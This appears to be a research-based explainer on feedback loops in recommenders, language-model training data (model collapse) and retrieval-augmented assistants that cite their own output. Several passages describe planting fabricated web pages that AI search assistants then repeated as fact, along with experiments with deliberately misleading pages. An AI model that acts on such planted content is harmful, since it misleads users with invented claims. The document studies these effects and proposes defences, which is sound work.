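Exploration helps measurement because showing items at random reveals the appeal of those the model would ignore. Suppose a site makes 10 million recommendations a day from a catalogue of 10,000 items and chooses 2% of them at random. Each item gets about 20 random showings a day, or 600 a month, which is enough to estimate a 10% click rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. If users click on random items half as often as on normal recommendations, the site loses about 1% of its clicks.

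Evidence that exploration prevents narrowing comes mainly from simulations. But in one simulation, when Jiang and colleagues added a little randomness to a recommender that knew users' interests perfectly, those interests became extreme faster, because the system found items that were even more habit-forming. Larger amounts of randomness slowed the process. The most effective remedy in their model combined exploration with a steady supply of new items, so that no single item appeared too often. A site could test a simpler version by limiting how often it recommends the same item or topic to one person.

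User controls have produced mixed results. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not significantly change. They did not choose the switch, so the trial is weak evidence about people who do. The experiment on X suggests another limitation, because a chronological feed still includes every account that the ranked feed led the user to follow. A more complete control would list those accounts and let the user remove them all at once.

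A recommender system can rank posts by whether users are predicted to say they were worth seeing, instead of by predicted clicks. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and asked users about individual posts. Twitter's ranking amplified angry posts and hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Reranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility in the feeds, but may also have reinforced echo chambers by favouring people's own side. The comparison used posts already collected from the platform, so it does not show how users or creators would adapt.

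A site can survey people about only a tiny share of what they see, so a model has to predict the remaining answers. If the survey covers only posts that the ranking selected, its data, like click data, will leave out all other posts. The site should include some randomly chosen posts in the survey and record the probability of showing each one. It should also check who responds, because people who are tired of the service may ignore the survey or have already left.

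## Keeping generated text from degrading training data

Language models can learn from the output of earlier models, much as a recommender retrains on clicks that its own rankings attracted. People publish model-written text on the web, and developers collect it along with everything else to train the next model. Repeating this can cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy. Researchers can easily produce it in an experiment, but whether it threatens working language models depends mostly on what developers do with older, human-written data.

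### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The simplest generative model is a bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance. Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 people, fits a curve to them, draws 100 artificial heights from that curve, fits a new curve to those, and keeps repeating the last two steps.

The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean is slightly closer to the sample than the true mean is, so the estimate is on average 1 − 1/*n* times the true variance, where *n* is the sample size. The next generation doesn't correct the error, so it compounds. With *n* = 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the original.

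A typical run keeps less variance than this average, which a few high-variance runs pull up. About half of all runs end with less than 13% of the original variance. The textbook correction, dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, keeps the average constant, but the typical run still ends with only about 36% of the original variance.

Rare cases disappear first. When 37% of the variance is left, the standard deviation is 61% of its original size. If the mean has not moved, the share of draws with heights more than one original standard deviation from it drops from 32% to about 10%. The share more than three original standard deviations away drops from one in 370 to about one in 1.4 million.

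Words can disappear too. A word that makes up 1% of a text has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 words, and a model that counts words will then give it a probability of zero. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) points out that an option missing from one generation never returns, and shows that an option's chance of being the last one left equals its share at the start. The patrol urn also has nothing pulling it towards the truth, but it keeps its old balls, so each new draw matters less. Here every generation starts afresh, and the drift continues until one option is left.

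Common sampling settings speed up the loss. Many text generators skip the least likely words, a method called top-p sampling. If the height generator left out the most extreme 5% of values, the variance would fall by about 24% per generation even with larger samples, and only 6% would remain after ten generations.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that training indiscriminately on generated content causes irreversible defects. In early collapse, a model loses rare events. In late collapse, its output narrows until it no longer reflects the structure of the original data.

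*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, concluded that the damage depends on discarding the old data. If each generation's output is added to the original data and the next model trains on all of it, the error stays below a fixed limit. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the 2024 paper's experiments confirmed this for several kinds of model, including language models.

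The bell curve shows why. When the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/*t* of the total at the *t*-th fit, so the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/(*nt*²) instead of 1 − 1/*n*. These factors approach 1 so quickly that the total loss is small. The table gives the expected variance as a share of the original for several ways of choosing the data, each starting from 100 real heights.

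| Data for each new fit | After 100 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 draws from the last fit | 37% | 0% |
| Draws from the last fit, growing in number as 100 × *t*^1.1 | 96% | 90% |
| 99 draws from the last fit and 1 new real height | 68% | 66% |
| 90 draws from the last fit and 10 new real heights | 95% | 95% |
| All earlier data and 100 draws from the last fit | 98% | 98% |

The second row follows a result in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) that models can avoid collapse without new real data if the sample size grows faster than linearly over successive fits. The number of draws becomes large, reaching about 16,000 for the hundredth fit.

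*Collapse or Thrive* compared replacing training data with accumulating it in several settings. Replacing the data led to collapse, while accumulating it kept models stable even as the share of real data approached zero. In a third arrangement, the data accumulated but each model trained on a subset of fixed size, as a developer with a limited budget might do, and performance declined slowly. Such a developer should reserve part of every training run for human text, because a random draw from the whole archive would contain less of it each time.

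Accumulating data does not always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it works under standard statistical assumptions, but also constructs artificial cases in which a method that learns correctly from real data still collapses arbitrarily fast. Developers also train models on each other's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) simulates networks of such models. Those with a stable outside source of data stayed accurate, while errors grew steadily in groups that learned only from one another.

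### Different meanings of "collapse"

*Strong Model Collapse* (Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict all this. It showed that models can collapse when as little as 1% of their training data is synthetic, and that a larger model or data set does not reliably prevent it, according to *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025).

Even 1% of faulty records can limit a model's accuracy. Suppose a model estimates an average whose true value is 50, and 1% of its records come from a faulty generator that averages 40. The estimate then tends towards 49.9, a bias of 0.1. If individual records have a standard deviation of 10, the random error with 10,000 records is also about 0.1. With a million records the random error falls to 0.01, but the bias is still 0.1. Adding more records would then barely improve the estimate, although it is already very close to the true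 value.

*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that models repeatedly trained on mixtures of real and generated data still converge to the truth. They do so at the learning rate of the underlying method or the rate set by the share of real data, whichever is lower. Each new generator in that setting also learns from real data, so its faults shrink, whereas the generator in the example never improves.

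According to *Context Collapse*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers use "model collapse" for several distinct failures. Under the strictest definition, called "total collapse" in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), a model ends up producing only a single token (a word or fragment of a word). Other writers use the term for the loss of rare cases, or for slower gains from extra data. The 1% result concerns slower gains and is not evidence that models will produce gibberish. Schaeffer's group also objected that many experiments train on purely synthetic data, which no developer needs to do. To judge a warning about collapse, a reader therefore needs to know what got worse in the experiment and whether the researchers had discarded the human data.

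### One real data point, and training that skips the obvious

Two papers on ways to prevent collapse made the news in 2026. In one, published in *Physical Review Letters*, Jangjoo and colleagues studied exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. They proved that maximum likelihood fitting collapses if a model is trained only on its own output, and that adding a single real data point can prevent this, even when generated points vastly outnumber it.

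The real point has to be added at every retraining, because the effect of a single point added once would soon be lost. Even then, avoiding collapse does not guarantee an accurate curve, as the third row of the table suggests. With one real height in every hundred, the curve keeps its width fairly well, but its centre is typically off by 0.58 original standard deviations.

The paper's formula for event counts gives an even weaker result when the events are rare. If the true average is 5 per hour and one real count enters each round, the fitted average is typically off by about 1.6. With 100 real counts per round, it is off by 0.16. But if the true average is 0.1 per hour and one real count enters each round, the fitted average is below about 0.01, a tenth of the correct value, half the time.

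King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) says that one outside data point prevents collapse "in all cases", but the underlying paper by Jangjoo and colleagues finds that the effect depends on the model and the source of the outside data. The paper also proposes using a prior or penalty that discourages extreme parameters instead, though the prior alone fails in its event-count example. The university reports a similar effect in another simple type of model and says the team has yet to test larger ones. Jangjoo and colleagues warn that large neural networks operate in a very different regime. Their work supports a steady supply of outside data for language models but does not show how much is enough.

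The other paper, by Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* and did test language models, though small ones with about a billion parameters. At each of six stages, the latest model regenerated the entire previous data set, and the researchers added a new portion of human text. The human share fell from 100% to about 15%. Their remedy, truncated cross-entropy, ignores any token that the model already gives a probability above 0.9, so training concentrates on less predictable text.

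One test measured how long models kept facts from the first portion of text, with guessing scoring 50%. With ordinary training, accuracy fell below 75% between the first and second regeneration. With the remedy, this took three regenerations. The paper reports the improvement as 2.3 times in its abstract and 1.7 times in its conclusion. On a broader set of tests, after five rounds of generated data, the remedy raised one model's average score from 52.9% to 55.5%. However, it had already raised that score by 1.8 points on purely human text, and a second model gained 0.8 points both before and after contamination. Much of the benefit on those tests therefore did not come from resisting collapse.

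The set-up was also harsher than what developers have to face, because the models rewrote the old human text, which a developer could keep in an archive. The researchers trained for ten passes over the data at every stage, which may have made the narrowing worse. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, found that such repetition can have this effect. They had a 1.7-billion-parameter model answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated the process for five rounds.

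Accuracy on separate questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of their variety, fell by 60% over four rounds. Accuracy on the fifth of answers the model was most confident in fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. Users who relied on the model's confidence would have been worse off, and an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this.

Sumit and colleagues traced most of the narrowing to training on each answer twice, and the rest to top-p sampling, which cuts off unlikely words. In theory, training a model on exact samples of its own output doesn't shift it in any particular direction on average. When they used each answer once and sampled without the cutoff, entropy stayed flat, though they ran that combination only once. A developer who trains a model on its own answers can easily make both changes.

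### How much of the web AI writes

For the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a tool that detects AI-generated text on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers can use for training data. In a random sample of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over one-third.

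The higher figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code. The Pew Research Center says 10% to 15% of pages have one, and these pages are not a random subset of the web. A separate study of pages in the Internet Archive found a similar figure of 35% for new content.

The detector also makes mistakes. It flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which gives a rough estimate of its false alarm rate. In early 2026 it flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, so the .edu and .gov figures are still near the false alarm rate. These figures don't measure how much AI text the detector misses.

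Most old pages stay online, so the web as a whole is closer to the table's last row than to its first. A developer who collects mainly recent pages to keep a model up to date gets a sample with a much larger share of generated text.

### What the progress of frontier models shows

The most advanced models have been getting better at predicting text, and at a faster rate than before, whereas serious damage from generated text should have made them worse. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. They found that log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about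 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8. Kaplan (2026) reported in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss is falling for Anthropic's models too.

This is strong evidence against the prediction that a contaminated web would soon halt progress. It doesn't show that contamination is harmless, because developers choose their training data and nobody has published a frontier model trained on the same web without the generated pages. Better methods may also have outweighed some damage.

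The record is even less informative about variety. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that the measure covers only pretraining, before developers shape how a model answers. Even in a broader test, an average would hide damage to rare material. If a dialect makes up 0.1% of the test text and a model's loss on it rises by 0.5, a severe decline, the average rises by only 0.0005. A little over one day of progress at the 2026 rate would cancel that out. *Dream machine* (2026) described the direct evidence on whether recent models have become more uniform as "mixed" in mid-2026.

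Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, built chains of generators and classifiers in which each new model learned at least partly from its predecessor's outputs. The generators converged on the majority group, even when the original data were unbiased. On CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, a chain that combined model collapse with performative prediction lost 15% of its accuracy and erased the minority group completely. Such chains are more closed than the training of a commercial model, so the result shows that minority groups are harmed if collapse occurs, but not how likely collapse is.

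Wyllie and colleagues reduced the harm by choosing training batches that represented each combination of group and label. This restores a group's numbers, but if the available examples of that group are generated, repeating them will not bring back the variety that earlier models lost.

### What a developer can do

The options work at different points in the loop, and a developer can combine them.

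| Choice | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep dated human archives | Preserves rare cases from before generated text spread | Contains nothing about later events |
| Filter new pages | Keeps a model current with less generated text | Misses some AI text and discards some human text |
| Verify generated data | Removes errors from deliberately generated material | Does not ensure variety |
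| Label output | Lets developers recognise generated text later | Works only if others label theirs and keep the labels |

Keeping an archive of human text has the best support from theory and experiment. Text from before November 2022 is the safest, and developers should store it unaltered, with a record of when it was collected and where it came from. Newer text has to come from sources that can vouch that people wrote it, such as publishers or paid writers. Adding human data can have side effects. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with human reference answers, the model became underconfident, although rescaling its confidence largely corrected this.

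Filtering reduces contamination but does not eliminate it. Suppose 35% of a million new pages are generated, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the human pages. The developer keeps 643,500 human pages and 35,000 generated ones, so the generated share falls to about 5%. The filter also discards 6,500 human pages, which would matter little if they were a random selection. If the detector flagged a fifth of the pages in one dialect, however, the filter itself would narrow the training data. A developer can check for this by running the detector on text from before 2022, where nearly every flag is a false alarm, and comparing the false-alarm rates by language, region and subject.

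Verification works well when something outside the model can determine whether an output is correct, for example by running a generated program or checking a proof. Sumit and colleagues cite research in which an imperfect external verifier brought early gains that later levelled off or reversed. A thousand correct solutions may all use the same method, so a developer should count distinct methods as well as errors.

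Researchers disagree about whether a model can check its own output. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that keeping the outputs in which a model is most confident prevents collapse under their assumptions. Truncated cross-entropy does nearly the opposite by ignoring confident tokens. In tests by Sumit and colleagues, truncation kept overall confidence about right, while training on the more confident half of the answers made overconfidence worse. They ran the second test only once. Even so, a model can be confidently wrong, so its confidence is a poor substitute for an independent signal.

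Developers can label generated text with a watermark, a statistical pattern that software can detect. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues note that few developers have adopted watermarks. A company can still label its own output, which at least helps it keep that output out of its next training set. Outside training, labels can help a search-based assistant recognise generated pages, which it can retrieve on the day they are published.

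Test data need the same protection as training data. A test set gathered from the current web would contain generated text, so a model could score better on it each year even as its output became less varied. It is safer for the developer to test on human text that is never used for training, and to score rare subjects and groups separately. A random sample of 10,000 documents would include only about ten in a dialect that makes up 0.1% of the text, so the developer would need to collect several hundred more. If the overall score improves while the score for that dialect falls, the training data probably need more human text in that dialect.

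## Keeping search-based assistants from relying on their own output

A generated page can affect a search-based assistant within a day of going online, but it can affect a model's training only when a developer next collects data. If the page came from one of the assistant's own answers, the assistant may start repeating itself or count several copies of one claim as agreement between sources. Either can happen without lowering its measured accuracy.

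### How an answer becomes a source

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search to the work of a language model:

1. Software collects documents, splits them into passages and stores them in an index, often with an embedding for each passage (a list of numbers that represents its meaning).
2. When a user asks a question, the system looks for passages that share words with it or have a similar embedding.
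3. A ranking program orders the matches and keeps the best few, often about ten.
4. The system puts those passages into the prompt with the question, and the language model writes an answer from them, usually with citations.

The loop closes when somebody publishes the assistant's answer, perhaps as an article, and the search index picks it up. The next person to ask the question gets an answer that draws partly on the last one. The model never changes, so freezing it gives no protection here, though freezing can protect a hospital's risk model.

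### An invented update and an invented contest

In *The AI Slop Loop*, search engine optimisation (SEO) specialist Lily Ray describes asking the AI search engine Perplexity for industry news in 2025 and reading about a "Perspective" update that Google had supposedly made that September. No such update existed. Both citations led to AI-generated articles on SEO agencies' blogs. Ray's theory is that the update first appeared in one AI-generated article, automated sites copied it, and the copies made the claim look well supported. Months later, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews (the generated answers above its search results) still described the update as real. Nobody has established which model wrote the first article, so it is unclear whether any assistant retrieved its own text.

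In January 2026, Ray published an AI-generated article about a different fake update, adding that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews repeated the story and connected the pizza to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated it but noted that it did not match Google's official announcements. Ray deleted the article after other sites began to spread it.

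Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, ran a similar test with a post that named Germain the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude did not, according to a BBC passage that Ray quotes. A Business Insider reporter then published a rival claim, but it failed to displace Germain's. Germain suspects that the BBC article exposing the hoax helped the original claim persist, because the article and several blog posts repeated it.

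Google told the BBC that such errors arise in "data voids", where few good pages exist on a subject. Both planted stories were about subjects of this kind. They show how little support an assistant needed to repeat a claim that nothing contradicted, but they are weaker evidence about well-documented subjects.

### Why accuracy fails as an alarm

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) measured how synthetic pages take over search results. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a standard data set for testing search, and found ten web pages for each through Google. GPT-5-nano, a small language model, then wrote 20 articles per question by combining random selections of those pages, with instructions to write like an SEO specialist. They added these articles to the pool one at a time until two-thirds of it was synthetic. They compared how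 pages were ranked by BM25, a common formula that scores pages by matching words, and by GPT-5-nano itself.

| Synthetic share of the pool | Share of top ten, BM25 | Share of top ten, language model | Answer accuracy, BM25 | Answer accuracy, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

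Synthetic articles appeared in the search results more often than expected from their share of the collection, and with BM25 they also received 87% of the citations in the final round. Accuracy barely changed because the synthetic articles took their facts from the original pages. A judging model rated 67% of the synthetic articles correct, compared with 52% of the originals.

An accuracy test measures whether an answer is right, not how many separate sources support it. Suppose eight of an assistant's ten search results derive from one web page. As long as that page is right, the assistant scores as well as it would with ten independent sources. If the page is wrong, eight results repeat the error and only two can contradict it. Yu and colleagues call this state brittle, though they did not test it by planting errors in the original pages.

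Tracking only accuracy can miss a decline in how well sources support an assistant's answers. Search Engine Journal reports an example from Google's AI Overviews, based on an analysis of 4,326 test questions that the New York Times commissioned. AI Overviews answered 85% correctly with the Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

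In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues used deliberately misleading pages. The writing model drafted articles without seeing the originals, then replaced names and figures with plausible false ones. With BM25, these pages filled 14% of the top results when they made up a third of the pool, 24% at half and 19% at two-thirds. With the language-model ranker, they filled 0.1% or less. The answering model almost never cited the misleading pages under either ranker. Accuracy ended at 65.6% with BM25 and 67.9% with the language-model ranker. Each figure is based on 1,000 questions and has a margin of error of about three points.

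The ranker that blocked nearly all the misleading pages still filled four-fifths of its places with well-written synthetic ones, so filtering for quality does not protect variety. The same model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the articles, ranked them and answered the questions, which may have favoured its own style. The experiment never fed the assistant's answers back into the pool, so it covers only the first half of the loop.

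### What happens when an assistant retrieves its own answers

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, closed the loop. In each round, a model answered a question ten times from a set of retrieved pages. The researchers had it expand some of those answers into articles and used them in the next round as self-authored sources, meaning documents that a model wrote from its own earlier answer and later retrieved. They tried three designs:

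- **Replace All** swaps every page for a new self-authored one after each round, for ten rounds.
- **Replace One** swaps a single original page per round, for 20 rounds.
- **Search** adds one self-authored article per round to a growing pool for 30 rounds. A search tool picks the ten best passages, so the original pages can keep competing.

For questions that asked for a comparison of named things, such as restaurants, a run counted as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same ones. For questions that asked for general advice, it counted as collapsed when every pair of answers in a sample paraphrased each other. The table gives the collapse rates for GPT-5.2 Chat before the first self-authored source and at the end.

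| Design | Questions about named things | Advice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

Across all models and designs, 79.6% of 1,528 runs ended in collapse, while about 8% met the definition of collapse at the start. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 collapsed too, in 69% to 98% of runs depending on the model and type of question. Without added self-authored sources, answers varied as much as usual.

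In the Replace One design, replacing one of five to ten source pages with a page the assistant had written itself raised the collapse rate on questions about named things from 3% to 23% in one round. Replacing every page raised it only slightly more, to 29%.

Which answers survive depends partly on chance. Druck and Smith ran the question "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" nine times and got different final lists. Even names that appeared in all ten answers at the start dropped out 7% to 10% of the time. Users want convergence when a question has one correct answer, such as a shop's closing time, but here the assistant converged on lists that its starting evidence did not favor over others.

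### The preference for self-authored sources

In the second round of the Replace One design, the model cited pages it had written from its own answers at a rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. AI authorship alone therefore made little difference to how often a page was cited.

The self-authored pages also answered the question more directly, which could have explained the gap. Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score every page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Among pages that scored 5 for directness, organisation and relevance, the model cited 38.2% of self-authored sources and 13.3% of originals. That comparison covers only 193 pages, but a regression on all the pages, adjusted for all eight scores, gave a similar result. Self-authorship added 26 percentage points to the citation rate, and AI authorship added nothing.

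The experiment can't show whether the model favours its own style or its own reasoning. The model may also cite the page it wrote because that page summarises the others in the set, so one citation can replace several. A test in which one model retrieves another's summaries would help separate these explanations.

The simulations also added no outside material while the self-authored articles accumulated, whereas on the real web new reviews and news would keep adding independent signals. Commercial assistants may already filter their results, and the models tested now have successors. Druck and Smith therefore say they have not proved that collapse is under way in deployed products. They work for Graphite, which advises firms on their visibility in AI search, according to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*. Graphite thus has a commercial interest in the subject, though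 it has published the raw data.

### How much five matching reports are worth

Bayes' rule combines evidence by multiplying the initial odds that a claim is true by the strength of each independent report, which is how many times likelier the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the initial odds are even and each report has a strength of 3. Five independent reports give odds of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. Five copies of one report give odds of only 3 to 1, or 75%, because the copies would exist whether or not the claim was true. An assistant that counts the copies as independent reports would calculate a 1 in 244 chance of being wrong, when the actual chance is 1 in 4.

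Many real cases fall in between, as when several assistants read the same document and make partly different mistakes. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows that *m* reports from one source are worth

*m* / [1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)]

independent reports, where *ρ* is the share of the variation in each report's error that comes from the common source. With five reports and *ρ* = 0.5, the formula gives 1.67 reports, or odds of about 6 to 1. No number of reports can be worth more than 1/*ρ*, which is two in this case. The formula is exact only for errors that follow bell curves and are equally correlated.

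Bara also tested the effect of this mistake using a small language model, which estimated fictional companies' revenue from short memos. A method that treated every estimate as independent produced ranges that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, they contained it 93% of the time.

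Text alone doesn't show whether two matching reports are independent or one copies the other. If each report is right 75% of the time, the claim they share has a 90% chance of being true when they are independent and a 75% chance when one is a copy. Any single estimate based on the text is therefore off by at least 7.5 percentage points in one of the two cases. Bara proves the general version of this result.

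Language models often treat copies of a claim as confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on false claims about invented people. When three outlets carried identical reports instead of one outlet carrying a single report, the share of claims accepted rose from 21% to 90% for phi4 and from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2, both small models. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of claims from a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 64% to 76%, which could be chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a similar finding, that paraphrased repetition can persuade a model more than distinct documents do. A source that an assistant wrote itself is this kind of paraphrased repetition.

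Telling the model about the copying is an unreliable fix. When Metales and colleagues added a note that all the reports came from one wire story, phi4 and Llama 3.2 did not change significantly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including true ones. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave newer models six reports from two sources and told them to count each source once. Where reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, which made their estimates worse because it discarded useful evidence. The instruction also worsened Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates in that setting, but improved them when the reports were pure copies. An operator should therefore test such an instruction on questions with known answers before adopting it.

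### Tracing claims to their first source

The most direct remedy is to check provenance, the record of where information first came from, at the time of the query. For each claim that matters, the system or a reviewer can take these steps:

1. Open the cited page and confirm that it supports the claim.
2. Follow its links and credits back to a page that reports its own observation, document or data.
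3. Group the retrieved pages by first source, and count the groups instead of the pages.
4. If only one group remains, look for a different kind of source or tell the user that the claim rests on one.

Tracing the "Perspective" update to its source would have led to two agency blogs, with no announcement from Google behind them. Many pages will be impossible to trace. Treating all of these as a single group is cautious, but it will undervalue some real evidence. Asking a second assistant adds little if both search the same index, because agents that share a source or a model supply less independent information than their number suggests, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026).

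Tracing can show that one report derives from another, but it cannot prove that two reports are independent. As Bara notes, both may share a source that neither records, and a publisher who wants to look independent can hide or falsify the record of its sources.

### Removing copies and limiting generated pages

Software can find copied text by comparing wording, without tracing its source. Metales and colleagues compared 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019 this way and linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. In a separate test, their detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 rewrites by language models.

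The test for rewrites flagged an article if fewer than 40% of its names, dates and figures were missing from an earlier article on the same subject. It caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. It recognised only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a common source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

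The researchers then inserted claims into real articles and showed phi4 either every report or one from each group of linked copies.

| How the false claims spread | Accepted, all reports shown | Accepted, one per group |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% |
| AI rewrites | 67% | 14% |
| AI rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two outlets that agree to lie | 62% | 61% |

The first row overstates how well the method works, because the same detector had found those groups of reprints. Phi4's acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points, but Llama 3.2's fell by 10 because repetition had also made it more likely to accept true claims. Removing copies did not help with colluding outlets, which do not copy each other.

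Detecting AI text is a weaker remedy for this loop. According to Druck and Smith, 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026 appeared to be AI-written, so removing all of them would discard a lot of material, most of which may be harmless. A detector would also have to be nearly perfect, because one self-authored source can start a collapse. And it would miss an article written by a person who took all of its ideas from an assistant.

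Excluding self-authored sources targets the cause more precisely. Outside researchers can't tell which web pages came from ChatGPT's answers, but the company that runs an assistant can compare new pages with its log of answers, subject to its rules on users' privacy. It can then leave out of its index any page that closely matches an earlier answer and cites nothing new. Allowing even one such page per query would probably be too lenient. No published experiment has tested this remedy, and Druck and Smith left filtering and more varied search results for later work.

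Another option is to search only trusted sites. Ray watched a paid version of ChatGPT limit its searches on a Google update to the pages of two named experts and give better answers. For open questions, a short list of approved sites also narrows the range of views, so an operator should reserve it for subjects with recognised authorities.

### Company document stores

A company's internal assistant can start retrieving its own output sooner than a public one, because staff save its answers in the same wiki that it searches. The studies above used news articles and web pages, so applying their findings to a company's internal documents is an extrapolation.

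Suppose a retailer accepts returns within 30 days. Its assistant once misreads the policy as 60 days, and four employees paste that answer into four wiki pages. The next search finds four pages that give 60 days and one that gives 30. If the assistant treats each page as independent 3-to-1 evidence for its figure, the odds favour the wrong answer by 81 to 3, or 27 to 1. With a record of where each page's figure came from, the assistant can trace all four pages to its own earlier answer. It can then trace that answer to the policy, which gives 30 days, and find that no independent source supports 60.

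A company can require that record in a way the open web cannot. Each saved page needs a field for who or what wrote it, which documents it used, and whether anyone has compared it with them. The company then has three choices:

- Keep generated pages out of the index. This is the simplest option and breaks the loop, but staff lose useful summaries.
- Use generated pages only as signposts, so that the assistant finds a summary but answers from the documents behind it.
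- Admit a generated page after a person has checked it against those documents. This suits high-stakes subjects but takes the most labour.

To check whether the loop is active, the company can keep a second index without any generated pages and ask the assistant the same 200 questions with each index every month, ten times each. Answers that vary less with the full index, or that differ from those given with the clean one, are worth reviewing. A growing share of citations that lead back to the assistant's own output is another warning sign. If employees often leave the origin field blank, the clean index will slowly fill with generated pages and the comparison will stop working.

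### Notes that agents save for themselves

An AI agent, which carries out tasks in several steps, may store its conclusions and retrieve them later. This creates a feedback loop inside one system, without a publisher or crawler.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied stores of notes that agents could add to but not delete from. In 220 runs that began with 90% of the notes false, all but 3.6% of the stores ended either mostly true or almost entirely false. An average across stores is therefore misleading, and an operator with many agents should inspect each store separately. Adding verified notes early mattered more than the proportion of verified notes. The agents in these runs retrieved notes at random. Ranking notes by relevance instead changed the share of stores that ended almost entirely false by 50 percentage points, so the figures won't transfer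 directly to other designs.

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, checking new notes for consistency helped the false majority, and marking where notes came from made no difference unless the marks correlated with whether the notes were true. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) recommends checking whether the original source supports a proposed note. This can add independent evidence if the source is outside the agent's own store. The agent's confidence in its notes is a poor substitute because, according to *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), agents that grade their own memories can come to trust them too much.

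Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) propose a more drastic approach in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, which is to keep the records and outcomes of past tasks, write fresh guidance for each new task when it seems useful, and discard that guidance afterwards. They describe how a faulty rule leads an agent to act wrongly and then derive the same rule again from the record of those actions, and deleting the rule doesn't remove the records it shaped.

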